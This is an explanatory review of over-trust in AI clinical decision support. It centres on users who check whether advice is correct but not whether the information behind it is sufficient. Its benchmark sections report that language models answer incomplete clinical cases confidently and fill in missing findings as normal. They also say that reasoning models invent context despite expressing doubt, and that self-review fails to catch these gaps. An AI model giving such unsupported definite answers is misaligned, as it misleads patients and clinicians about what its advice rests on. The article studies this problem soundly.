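# Over-trust in AI Clinical Decision Support: Why Users Fail to Check Whether the Information Is Sufficient

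## What clinical decision support is and what over-trust means

Clinical decision support is software that advises a clinician or patient on the likely diagnosis, urgency (triage) or treatment of an individual case. Older kinds are built into hospital record systems or used in radiology departments, and the newest is a chatbot that anyone can open on a phone. Over-trust is an informal term for relying on such advice more than is warranted.

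Suppose a 54-year-old woman has had pain in the left side of her chest since the morning. She tells a chatbot that she moved furniture yesterday, that the pain gets worse when she twists, and that she has no fever. It answers "muscle strain" and advises her to rest and take ibuprofen. Nobody has recorded an electrocardiogram (ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) or measured her troponin, a protein that leaks into the blood when heart muscle is injured. A hospital tool that works from the triage note, before either test is back, could give the same answer.

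She can check that answer for correctness, meaning whether the advice fits the facts at hand, and for sufficiency, meaning whether those facts are enough to decide on. The advice does fit the heavy lifting, the pain on movement and the absence of fever. But those facts are not enough, because a heart attack can come with much the same story, and the ECG and troponin results that would help tell the two apart are missing. A careful user can complete the correctness check, find nothing wrong, and never think to check for sufficiency.

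Both checks are forms of verification, which means consulting information other than the advice itself, such as an ECG. Asking the chatbot whether it is sure does not count. If the woman stops at "muscle strain", she has made the error doctors call premature closure, which is settling on a diagnosis before anyone has looked for findings that could overturn it. The tool could have abstained, either by withholding an answer or by prompting her to get the tests first.

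### What the systems show their users

Rule-based alerts are the simplest kind of clinical decision support. Somebody writes a condition in advance, for instance that the patient takes a blood thinner and the doctor is ordering aspirin, and the software displays a short warning, often halfway through an order, whenever the record meets it. No warning can mean that the order is safe, that nobody wrote a rule for this danger, or that the patient's allergy was never entered in the record.

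Image classifiers learn from large collections of labelled images and then sort new ones. They display a label, a score, or a box around a suspicious spot. Some of the best evidence in favour of decision support comes from this group. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the Swedish MASAI trial, where AI support raised cancer detection in breast screening from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. In a colonoscopy trial from the same review, live detection software raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. Doctors can check the software's output fairly easily by looking at the marked spot in the same image, but the image leaves out other relevant information, such as a lump the patient felt last week.

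Assistants built on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that answers in ordinary language, include general chatbots and specialised clinical products. The best-known specialised product in the United States is OpenEvidence, which answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 149 practising physicians compare OpenEvidence with three general models on 620 questions that doctors had asked and 187 from an existing benchmark. They did the study because most earlier tests of such tools used hypothetical or exam-style questions. Their graders judged the answers but not how doctors used them.

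An LLM assistant gives the user a few paragraphs of fluent prose, often with references. The references are less of a safeguard than they appear. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language blog post, relays a warning from the editors of the medical journal *JAMA* that an answer may misinterpret the work it cites, or cite work that isn't relevant to the patient.

An alert takes its input from the record and an image classifier takes it from the scanner, but a chatbot's input is whatever the user chooses to type. The woman with chest pain left out the ECG because she did not have one, and perhaps because she did not know that it mattered.

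### How many people use them

In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 72% of US physicians said in early 2026 that they had brought at least one AI application into their practice, up from 38% in 2023. The survey's headline figure of 81% also counts the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. Much of this use is paperwork. The most common application was summarising research and standards of care (39%), and only 17% used AI to help with diagnosis, compared with 12% in 2024.

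Other surveys give higher numbers because they ask broader questions. In a West Health-Gallup survey of 1,007 US clinicians, 89% had used AI for work in the past year (Thompson, 2026, *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*). Among the primary care doctors, 76% routinely used it to look up symptoms and conditions, and 53% had used it to review patients' test results or imaging. In a survey of 355 clinicians by Wolters Kluwer Health, a vendor, 38% of physicians and 32% of nurses used AI several times a day, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer Health survey examines AI use and concerns among clinicians, patients*.

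Unlike surveys, usage logs don't depend on what people remember and admit. In October 2026, *JAMA* published a study of a large set of these logs. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that OpenEvidence grew from 355 monthly active users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Clinical decisions accounted for 51.9% of the queries, and diagnosis in particular for 13.9%. Three of the study's co-authors work for the company, which also supplied the data, and the logs don't record whether the answers were right or what happened to the patients.

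KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, found in May that 29% of adults used AI tools for health information or advice at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. Over a whole year, the share was 32%, according to KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026). Some of these people want a lab result explained in plain words. Others try to diagnose themselves, as the woman with chest pain did. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) lists self-diagnosis among the reasons users gave and reports that nearly all users found the information helpful.

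### Trust, reliance and two kinds of error

Trust is the belief that a system's advice is dependable, which is different from finding the advice helpful. Reliance is acting on the advice. Researchers measure trust by asking people about it and reliance by observing what they decide, and the two can differ widely. In a survey of more than 5,500 US adults in late 2025, Gallup found that only 4% of those who used AI for health information strongly trusted its accuracy. Yet based on the same survey, an estimated 14 million or so adults had skipped a visit to a provider after using AI. A questionnaire about trust would therefore have been a poor guide to who skipped a visit, though some of those visits may have been unnecessary.

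Confidence in one's own judgement is a third quantity. KFF found that 56% of adults, and 69% of monthly users, felt confident that they could tell true from false health information from a chatbot. An opinion poll can't measure calibration, the match between people's confidence and how often they are right, without giving them answers to judge.

Over-reliance means following advice that is wrong or that the available information does not support. Suppose the woman rests, takes ibuprofen, and turns out to have a strained muscle. The advice was right, but she still over-relied on it because none of the information she had ruled out a heart attack. A study that scores only outcomes would count her case as a success. Under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right and supported, as when a doctor dismisses a valid drug warning because the last twenty were useless.

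Automation bias is the tendency to let automated advice replace one's own search for and weighing of information. The idea draws heavily on research on aviation, where crashes continued after the introduction of automatic pilots. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious-disease medicine, cites the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues, who argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other diagnostic information and less likely to think hard about all the information they have. The first failure means that users don't check whether the information is sufficient, and the second makes them worse at checking whether the advice is correct. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that the effect is reportedly strongest when the machine advises that the case is normal, which is roughly what "muscle strain" means.

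The resulting mistakes come in two forms. In a commission error, the user does something wrong because the system advised it. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of computer-read ECGs in which clinicians accepted a false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, and in 10% the patient received unnecessary drugs. In an omission error, the user misses something because the system did not flag it. Both can affect the same patient. If the woman is having a heart attack, sending her home with painkillers on the tool's advice is a commission error, and failing to order an ECG because no warning appeared is an omission error.

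### How researchers measure reliance

One common experiment has three steps. The user decides, sees the advice, and decides again. Because the first judgement comes before the advice, the order is human-first; in an AI-first study the advice is on the screen from the start. The simplest measure is the switch rate: among cases where the user's first answer differed from the advice, how often did the user change to the advice? For numerical judgements researchers compute the weight of advice:

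weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a doctor first puts the chance of a heart attack at 20%, reads a machine estimate of 5%, and settles on 8%. The doctor has moved 12 of the 15 percentage points toward the machine's estimate, which is a weight of 0.8 on the advice. A weight of zero means the doctor ignored the advice, and a weight of one means the doctor fully adopted it.

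The human-first design records each time a person changes their answer after seeing the advice. However, it requires people to commit to an answer first, which many do not do at work. A clinician who has just written down an answer has a position to defend, unlike one who opens the chatbot before thinking about the case, so human-first studies may understate reliance in ordinary use. They also cannot measure reliance when the first answer already agrees with the advice.

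Other studies randomly assign users or cases to correct or incorrect advice, ideally with a third condition that offers no advice. People make many mistakes unaided, so only the errors beyond that baseline can be attributed to the system. Bresnick (2026), in *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?*, describes a study of this type in *Nature Medicine*, in which lay people judged pictures of skin conditions. A wrong AI diagnosis without an explanation lowered their accuracy by 14.6%.

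*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an older experiment that applied the comparison to rule-based alerts, testing correct alerts, incorrect alerts and no support. Correct support cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to flag a dangerous prescription, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people working without software. Omission errors outnumbered commission errors by 13.5% overall, but the difference was statistically significant only for simple tasks with interruptions.

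Studies that report only one average can hide all this. In the invented example below, a user judges 100 cases alone and then 100 equivalent cases with a system that is right in 90 of them.

| Cases the user gets right | System right (90 cases) | System wrong (10 cases) | All 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| With advice | 86 | 2 | 88 |

Accuracy rises from 70% to 88%, a large gain, but in the ten cases where the system fails, the user's correct answers fall from seven to two. The advice does harm in the cases that justify having a human in the loop. A user who copied every answer without reading the case would score 90%, more than the user in the table, so average accuracy cannot distinguish good judgement from copying.

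Gaining twenty-three cases is often worth losing five. If both percentages in the prescribing experiment refer to the same unaided error rate, a rough estimate is that support lowers total errors as long as it is incorrect in fewer than about 40% of cases (0.588 ÷ (0.588 + 0.866)). But this estimate counts all errors equally, even though a missed heart attack is worse than a needless ECG. It also assumes that the system fails as often in use as it did in testing. A tool that developers tested on complete cases may fail far more often on the incomplete ones that users type in.

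Both designs usually score the advice against a known answer, so they measure over-reliance on wrong advice. Measuring over-reliance on unsupported advice requires a different experiment, in which the researcher withholds a decisive finding and counts how many users notice that it is missing.

Sánchez also recommends testing the clinician and the system together, because clinicians using an accurate model are not necessarily as accurate as the model. In the review's one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, physicians with access to the LLM GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. Under-reliance may partly explain why physicians with access scored lower than the model. Blind copying cannot explain the gap, since it would have brought their scores close to the model's.

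### What counts as expertise

Expertise has at least three parts: training, experience in the task at hand, and knowledge of the tool. A person can have plenty of one and little of another, but studies often divide users into experts and lay people as if expertise were a single quantity.

Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) reports that, in OpenEvidence's logs, the share of questions outside the asker's own specialty ranged from 35% in the lowest field to 88% in emergency medicine. The emergency medicine figure is hard to interpret because emergency doctors treat every organ, so almost any question they ask will carry another specialty's label. The figures for narrower fields are more informative. About 70% of surgeons' questions concerned non-surgical topics, and 73% of anesthesiologists' questions lay outside anesthesiology, according to TechTarget's *AI-based clinical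 intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* Clinicians mostly searched for studies and guidelines within their specialty and asked for basic information about diseases and drugs outside it. Because people ask about what they do not know, clinicians often consult the system where they are least equipped to check its answers.

Clinicians almost everywhere know little about the tool. Only 20% of the clinicians in the West Health-Gallup survey had received any formal training on AI. The American Medical Association counted training from any source and found that 73% of physicians had received some, but only 11% of those said they had received a lot.

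In the chest-pain case, a cardiologist would immediately ask for the ECG. A dermatologist learned to do the same at medical school but may not have needed to for twenty years. The woman has no medical training, but she alone may know that her father died of a heart attack at 50, which she did not think to type and the chatbot did not prompt her for. Any of the three could mistake the hospital tool's answer for an interpretation of the ECG if nobody had explained that the tool uses only the triage note.

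## Incomplete cases: when the information does not support an answer

In decision theory, a case contains enough information when no further obtainable finding would improve the decision enough to justify the expense, delay, discomfort and risk of getting it. Decision theorists call that improvement the value of information.

Suppose the woman with chest pain has gone to an emergency department, where a doctor must either send her home or admit her. All the numbers in this example are invented. Based on her story alone, the chance that she is having a heart attack is 3%. Sending her home if she is having one does 100 units of harm, admitting her if she is not does 4, and either correct decision does none. The doctor can also order a test that is positive in 95% of people who are having a heart attack (its sensitivity) and negative in 90% of people who are not (its specificity).

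| Choice | Average loss if she is having a heart attack (3%) | Average loss if she is not (97%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send her home | 100 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Admit her | 0 | 4 | 3.88 |
| Test, then follow the result | 5 | 0.4 | 0.54 |

If a tool answers "muscle strain" and advises her to go home and rest, its explanation is more likely than a heart attack, and its advice is the better of the two actions available without the test. But testing first lowers the expected loss from 3.00 to 0.54, or to 0.74 if the test itself adds a loss of 0.2.

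value of the test = 3.00 − 0.54 = 2.46

"Probably not a heart attack" is correct but not enough to act on, because the test is worth about twelve times what it costs.

The test is valuable because its result can change what the doctor does. A positive result raises the chance of a heart attack from 3% to about 23%, and the doctor should then admit her. A negative result lowers it to about 0.17%. Sending her home after a negative result carries an expected loss of 0.17, so even a perfect second test could save no more than that, which is less than the first test cost. The doctor therefore has sufficient information, unless a cheaper test is available.

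With these losses, testing is the best choice whenever the chance of a heart attack is between about 0.6% and 40%. Below that range the doctor can send the patient home untested, and above it the doctor should admit her without waiting for the result. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought this kind of reasoning to medical readers in 1980, in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*. Few doctors could put numbers on their own losses, but the range is wide enough that it hardly matters here whether the woman's true chance is 2% or 10%.

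The same probability can be sufficient for one decision and insufficient for another. If the 3% possibility were a minor condition that did only 5 units of harm when missed, the expected harm of sending her home would be 0.15 units, and a test with a burden of 0.2 units would not be worth doing. Sufficiency also depends on what information the person deciding can obtain. The woman at home with her phone would have to go to hospital for an ECG, so the useful answer from the chatbot would be to go. A ship's doctor who is days from port and has no ECG machine has to decide from the patient's story alone.

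### Why the missing fact is hard to notice

Suppose the woman's neighbour has the same pain after the same afternoon of moving furniture, but has already been to hospital. She types the same story and adds that her ECG was normal and that two troponin tests, taken hours apart, were negative. The chatbot could well give both women the same diagnosis and the same advice about ibuprofen, possibly in the same words, even though only the neighbour has given it enough information to support that answer well.

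A reader can check whether an answer is correct by comparing it with the facts on the screen. To check whether those facts are sufficient, the reader needs a list of what should be there, which has to come from training or a written protocol.

A symptom missing from a record is also ambiguous. If a note does not mention pain spreading to the left arm, the patient may have none, or nobody may have asked. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) uses "reasoning from silence" to mean the skill of treating an unmentioned symptom as a possible gap in the questioning. It also argues that standard tests of medical AI rarely score three behaviours: seeking the missing warning sign, deferring when the information is insufficient, and escalating because a diagnosis is dangerous even though it is improbable. The chest-pain calculation illustrates the third behaviour.

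Doctors made the mistake of premature closure long before they had software to help them. Psychologists have also described two related errors in diagnosis. Search satisficing means ending the search once a plausible explanation has turned up, and anchoring means holding on to a first impression as new results arrive. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) describes all three as typical of novice clinicians. It draws on an account in which a doctor moves from quick pattern recognition to deliberate testing only after recognising that the first impression is not enough.

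Decision support can supply that first impression before the search begins. A doctor who has to work out an explanation for the pain may notice that the ECG is missing, but one who is given an explanation can skip that work. This is an inference about how the error would arise and needs testing on users.

Ordering every test for every patient would not solve the problem. Under the invented losses above, testing a patient with a 0.1% chance of a heart attack has about six times the expected loss of sending her home. A good sufficiency check therefore has to identify the cases where a missing fact matters. Software that did this reliably would relieve the user of a difficult task.

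### Whether models hold back

In *MediQ*, Li, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) tested early chatbots (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 3) on multiple-choice exam cases cut down to the patient's age, sex and main complaint. Unless explicitly offered the option of asking a question, the models always answered and never requested more information. One shortened case described a 40-year-old woman with poor sleep, little appetite and tiredness, and the model had to choose one of four drugs for her. The deleted text included her hopelessness, poor concentration and weight loss.

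A year later, *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) included the cases from that study among 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should decline to answer as asked. One example gives a dog's prednisone dose per kilogram but not her weight, and asks how much to give her. The researchers counted a reply as an abstention even if it only expressed uncertainty or added a caveat. Abstention on the MediQ cases was still close to zero for the models tested, which included GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Making a model larger had almost no effect.

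The same study found that extra training in step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse, by 24% on average in the two models that the researchers could compare with their original versions. These models often invented the missing context and gave a definite answer, even after expressing doubt in their written reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found, outside medicine, that reasoning models have some internal representation of whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it by abstaining. Developers may be able to reduce this problem through training. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an attempt to do so using a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, mostly outside medicine.

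Some missing information cannot change the decision, as the chest-pain example shows, yet most of these tests rest on the assumption that a model should decline whenever something is missing. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) separates gaps that could change the decision from gaps that could not. It uses 16 clinical scoring systems, which add up points for a patient's findings and compare the total with a threshold.

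One of these is the CHADS₂ score, which estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation. It gives two points for a previous stroke and one each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and a total of two means high risk. If the record shows a previous stroke but leaves out the blood pressure, the patient is at high risk whatever the blood pressure turns out to be. If diabetes is the only risk factor on record and the blood pressure is again the only item missing, nobody can say. In general, a record contains too little information when

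lowest possible score < threshold ≤ highest possible score

The researchers asked eight models whether each patient met the criterion, with "Unable to determine" as a third option. They tested each model only on scoring systems it had explained correctly. A second version of the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, warned that a wrong answer would have terrible consequences, and told the model to choose "Unable to determine" when unsure. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the incomplete records.

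| Model | Enough information, plain prompt | Too little, plain prompt | Enough information, cautious prompt | Too little, cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85 | 11 | 85 | 57 |
| o3-pro | 97 | 34 | 97 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 82 | 57 | 86 | 70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 43 | 100 | 67 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93 | 57 | 93 | 77 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81 | 64 | 62 | 86 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89 | 32 | 89 | 43 |
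| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 62 | 72 | 69 |

On complete records, every model scored at least 93%. With too little information and a plain prompt, GPT-5.2 correctly declined to answer only 11% of the time. In 102 of the 125 wrong answers that models gave after step-by-step reasoning, the model had filled in a plausible value for the missing item. Usually it had treated an unmentioned finding as absent. For the woman with chest pain, the equivalent would be to assume a normal ECG.

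Under the cautious prompt, all eight models declined more often when they should have, and six lost no accuracy on the records that contained enough information. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that reducing premature answers inevitably produces more needless abstention, but in their figures this trade-off appears mainly in Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. Each percentage is based on about thirty answers or fewer, so small differences mean little, but a jump from 11% to 57% is hard to attribute to chance. Even the best result under the cautious prompt still included unsupported answers in 14% of the insufficient cases, and ordinary users do not write prompts like that one.

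The benchmark applies a stricter standard than the value of information. It treats a case as undecidable if the missing item could move the case across the threshold, however unlikely that is and however much the item would cost to obtain. The advantage is that the right answer is indisputable, which is rarely true of a diagnosis from symptoms.

The researchers also had each model review its own answers in a separate session. Keeping only the answers that a model judged correct did not improve its performance on cases with insufficient information. A user who asks a chatbot "are you sure?" is therefore unlikely to discover that information is missing.

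The same behaviour seems to occur in free-text diagnosis. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* describes a test on 1,000 simulated headache consultations, with patient histories ranging from full to sparse. The models' confidence did not fall as the histories got sparser, even where the models were wrong. With a complete history, models of the same class had identified the correct diagnosis 97.5% of the time, in cases that included subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain.

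### Whether models can collect what is missing

When *MedClarify* (2026) hid one category of information at a time from Llama 3.3 70B, such as laboratory results, imaging or past medical history, the model's diagnostic accuracy fell. A chatbot that asks good questions could obtain missing information itself.

Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, measured how much a model can recover by interviewing. Their method, known as CRAFT-MD, gives a written case to one AI system that plays the patient and answers in lay terms. The model under test takes the history and then makes a diagnosis. They used 2,000 cases from 12 specialties and ran GPT-4 under several conditions:

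| What GPT-4 had to work with | Correct choice among four diagnoses |
|---|---|
| The full written case | 82.0% |
| The patient's opening complaint only | 52.0% |
| An interview with the simulated patient | 62.7% |
| A one-paragraph summary of that interview | 66.9% |

Interviewing the patient recovered about a third of the accuracy lost when the written case was removed. Summarizing the conversation added four points. Because the summary contained only what the patient had revealed, this gain reflects the difficulty of piecing facts together from a long exchange. Most of the remaining 15-point gap probably comes from facts that GPT-4 never drew out. Without the four answer options, GPT-4 scored 48.6% on written cases and 26.4% after an interview. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* independently applied the method to neurosurgery board questions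 and also found lower accuracy in conversation.

Doctors can order tests as well as ask questions. *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2024) added a simulated examiner that returns results, such as an ECG, when the model requests them. Within a limit of 20 exchanges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet diagnosed 62.1% of the exam-based cases correctly, GPT-4 51.6% and Llama 3 70B 19%. Cutting the limit to 10 exchanges lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 52% to 25%, most likely because it had gathered too little information. Raising the limit to 30 also reduced its accuracy slightly.

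*AgentClinic* (2026), in the version published in *npj Digital Medicine*, reports that human physicians performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the models. Diagnosing through a text exchange with a simulated patient is hard for anyone, so part of the drop from exam scores comes from the format rather than from a weakness specific to AI.

Simply telling a model to ask questions can make it less accurate. In MediQ, models that could either ask or answer at each turn were 11.3% less accurate than models that answered straight away from the same sparse facts. Li and colleagues added a separate step in which the model rated its confidence before every turn, giving reasons and repeating the rating several times. This raised accuracy by 22.3%, but accuracy was still 10.3% lower than when the models had all the information from the start.

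In the broadest recent test, Braitsch and colleagues gave 32 models 20 difficult blood cancer cases, each in three rounds that ran from the first outpatient visit to the choice of long-term treatment. The models had to request information one item at a time before giving a diagnosis and a plan. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1% overall, and the average was 56.3%. The models obtained about 57% of the available information in the first two rounds but only 26% in the third, where several requested just one or two items before answering. They did not request the genetic results that determine the treatment.

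Models that collected more of the available information were also more accurate (a correlation of 0.69). This does not prove that the weaker models would have done better if they had asked for more, since a stronger model may be better at both collecting information and diagnosing. Scores fell between rounds partly because the last round required a more exact diagnosis. Many answers that lost marks in that round named the right broad disease but not the right subtype.

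The paper attributes the failures mainly to search satisficing, anchoring and premature closure. The evidence for anchoring is substantial. Of 323 first-round diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 66% were still not fully correct in the last round. Models differed a lot, though, and Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its early mistakes. The evidence for the other two is weaker, because the annotators found a reasoning error in only 89 of 1,008 reasoning traces. On a scale for judging clinical reasoning, 91% of the traces passed the threshold for high quality, scoring highest for explanation and lower for considering alternatives. A reader who judged these answers by their reasoning would have had little warning that the model had not looked at the genetic results.

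Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, also finds that models often diagnose complete cases well but struggle when they have to find the decisive evidence themselves. High exam scores are therefore a poor guide to how well a chatbot will handle an account a patient types from memory.

### Knowing when to stop asking

A chatbot that asks questions must also determine when it has enough information to stop. Johri and colleagues had dermatologists read 180 of the simulated interviews, 45 for each of four models, and say whether a single most likely diagnosis was possible at the point where the model stopped. It was possible in 53% of GPT-4's interviews and 31% of GPT-3.5's. GPT-4 therefore gave a diagnosis in nearly half of its interviews when a specialist reading the same exchange could not have chosen one. The dermatologists judged the relevant medical history complete in a larger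 share of GPT-4's interviews, 71%.

Newer models often act differently on the same evidence. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested three models on 50 synthetic cases, each in four versions that revealed 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the recorded evidence. The models were not told how much was hidden. Each could diagnose, request one more item, or hand the case to a clinician. In 137 of the 200 versions, the three models did not all choose the same action.

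Qwen 3.8 27B requested more information in 80% of cases when it had a quarter of the evidence, and in 50% when it had all of it. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave a diagnosis in 92% of cases whether it had three quarters of the evidence or all of it. GPT-5.6 Terra handed cases to a clinician more often than Gemini did. Some of these differences may reflect the settings, since the researchers switched off reasoning for GPT-5.6 Terra and did not fix a reasoning setting for the other two.

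Qwen's requests for more information at full evidence were not necessarily mistakes, even though the record had nothing left to reveal. These records contain only symptoms and medical history, and the case of the woman with chest pain shows that both can be fully recorded before the decisive test has been done. Yang and Wu acknowledge that their cases come with a correct diagnosis but no correct answer to whether a model should diagnose, ask or defer. Their results therefore show that the models differ in when they choose each option, but not which model chooses best.

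The information Qwen asked for was not clearly more useful to it than information picked at random. In 105 cases where Qwen asked for more, the researchers compared the item it chose with one drawn at random from the same hidden evidence. Qwen went on to diagnose in 68% of cases after receiving its chosen item, compared with 57% after a random item. The share of cases that ended in a correct diagnosis rose less, from 38% to 44%, and about two thirds of the diagnoses it made were correct either way. Neither increase was clearly distinguishable from chance. Where the two items differed, Qwen's choice led to the better outcome 16 times and to the worse one 16 times.

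If that pattern holds in larger samples, a follow-up question from a chatbot is weak evidence that it has found what was missing. If it asked the woman whether the pain got worse when she breathed in, and then confirmed muscle strain, she might reasonably feel reassured, even though she would still have no ECG.

Adding the option to ask did not make Qwen safer overall either. The version that could ask avoided 14 of the 32 wrong diagnoses made by a version that could only diagnose or abstain, but it also missed 43 of that version's 105 correct ones. It made new errors in other cases, so the total rate of wrong diagnoses was almost unchanged.

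### Whether people notice

These benchmarks all measure whether a model asked, abstained or guessed, but not how often a doctor or patient reading its answer would have noticed that information was missing. They contain little evidence about people. In the CRAFT-MD study, dermatologists who diagnosed written skin cases themselves got 86% to 87% right. They also expressed uncertainty about many of the cases from public sources because they would have needed a picture to be sure. But these were specialists working in their own field, with no AI answer in front of them.

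Watanabe and colleagues did not test any people. They put human performance at "theoretically 100%", reasoning that anyone who knows the scoring rules can work out whether a record is sufficient. That may be true of a physician who has the rules at hand and time to apply them, but it is a poor guide to how a busy physician would perform after reading "low risk" on a screen. They also suggest that a model's correct explanations may make it seem reliable and lead users to overlook its failures on incomplete cases, especially if those users are trainees, allied health workers or patients. This prediction is plausible, but the benchmark cannot test it.

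The benchmark's cases could be used to test whether a model's confident answer makes clinicians less likely to check that the information is sufficient. One group of clinicians would see the CHADS₂ record without the blood pressure, along with a model's confident answer, and a comparison group would see the same record alone. The experiment would also need records that are incomplete but still contain enough information for an answer, because a clinician who requests every missing item has not shown any judgement about which ones matter.

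Suppose, with invented numbers, that clinicians working alone request a missing item 70% of the time when it matters and 30% of the time when it does not. With advice on the screen, the rates fall to 45% and 5%. The clinicians now miss more of the important gaps, but the difference between the rates is still 40 points, so they have become less inclined to ask for anything while still asking more often when it matters. If only the first rate had fallen, to 45%, the advice would have made them worse at telling which gaps mattered. The two results would call for different remedies, but a study that used only insufficient records could not distinguish them, because the request rate for those records is 45% in both.

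Experiments with wrong advice cannot supply these numbers, because in most of them the user can find the error by rechecking the case, while rereading the woman's message would not reveal what is missing. People also do not necessarily do worse with missing information than with wrong advice. Many emergency departments routinely record an ECG for every adult with chest pain, which would catch the omission even if the doctor completely believed the chatbot. The danger is greater where no such routine exists, as with vague tiredness or a headache that came on over lunch, and at home, where only the patient could notice that something is missing.

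## How people check automated advice, and why they check less

Before acting on a machine's advice, a user can decide whether to look for other information, look at some of it, and weigh it against the advice. Suppose a hospital computer warns a junior doctor that an antibiotic will interact with a patient's heart medicine. The doctor can cancel the antibiotic at once, or first read about the interaction in a drug reference and compare it with the patient's doses and kidney function. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have seen users go wrong at every stage. Their early evidence came mostly from aircraft cockpits and simulated industrial plants.

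### Where checking breaks down

Some users never check automated advice. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, psychologists who studied pilots in the 1990s, saw automation bias as a mental shortcut. The pilot in effect assumes that there is a fault if the computer reports one and that all is well if it doesn't. *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012), a doctoral thesis that reviews this research, gives an omission error rate of 55% for one of Mosier and Skitka's cockpit studies. Omission errors, in which a pilot misses a fault that the computer didn't report, are hard to avoid because the pilot has to keep scanning the instruments without any sign that something is wrong.

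Other users check some of the relevant information, but not enough. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process-control system with a decision aid that diagnosed faults. For each diagnosis, the researchers compared the readings needed to verify it with those participants actually inspected. For example, an operator who opened three of six necessary readings would have done half of a full check. Participants generally checked too little, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked least. This measure is more informative than a simple count of opened readings because some faults take more readings to verify than others.

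People can also look at evidence that contradicts the advice without taking it in. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* cites experiments outside medicine in which some people inspected all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice. Human-factors researchers call this "looking but not seeing". The junior doctor could open the right page, read that kidney disease calls for a lower dose, and fail to connect this with the patient's blood results.

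Users' own accounts of how they checked are weak evidence, because their memories can be wrong too. When Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues gave pilots a false engine-fire warning in a simulator, some pilots later recalled supporting signs that the simulator had never displayed.

### What the reviews found

Human-factors researchers often distinguish automation bias from complacency, which is a lapse in monitoring. According to Goddard, complacency typically appears when people have several tasks at once and attend to the manual ones instead of watching the automated one. For example, a nurse with four patients might stop glancing at a monitor because its alarm has always worked. A doctor shows automation bias by accepting the computer's reading of an ECG without looking at the tracing.

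Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link complacency to missing advice and automation bias to incorrect advice. But Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, treat the two as overlapping effects in which attention is central and which vary with the person, the situation and the system. Their account helps explain how people can look at a page without seeing what is on it, because their attention is elsewhere.

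*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed the research with a focus on health care, and Goddard's thesis describes the review in detail. Of 13,821 papers, 74 studies qualified, including 30 from health care and 26 from aviation. Only four were similar enough to pool. In those four, clinicians made the error being studied in 54% of cases when the computer's output was wrong, and in 42% of cases without that output. The pooled relative increase in risk was 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%).

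Participants would probably have given most of those wrong answers without the computer. Three of the four studies were about ECGs. The fourth compared how well nurses spotted errors in computer-generated and handwritten orders, so it tested the format of an order more than the influence of advice.

Four other studies in the review recorded clinicians' answers before and after they consulted a system. In 6% to 11% of cases, clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one. In one study, 7% of cases went from right to wrong, but the share of correct answers still rose from 29% to 50%. These studies did not control for clinicians changing their minds on their own, so the system may not have caused every switch. Goddard also notes that researchers rarely stated how often the system was wrong, so it is hard to say how much users should have checked.

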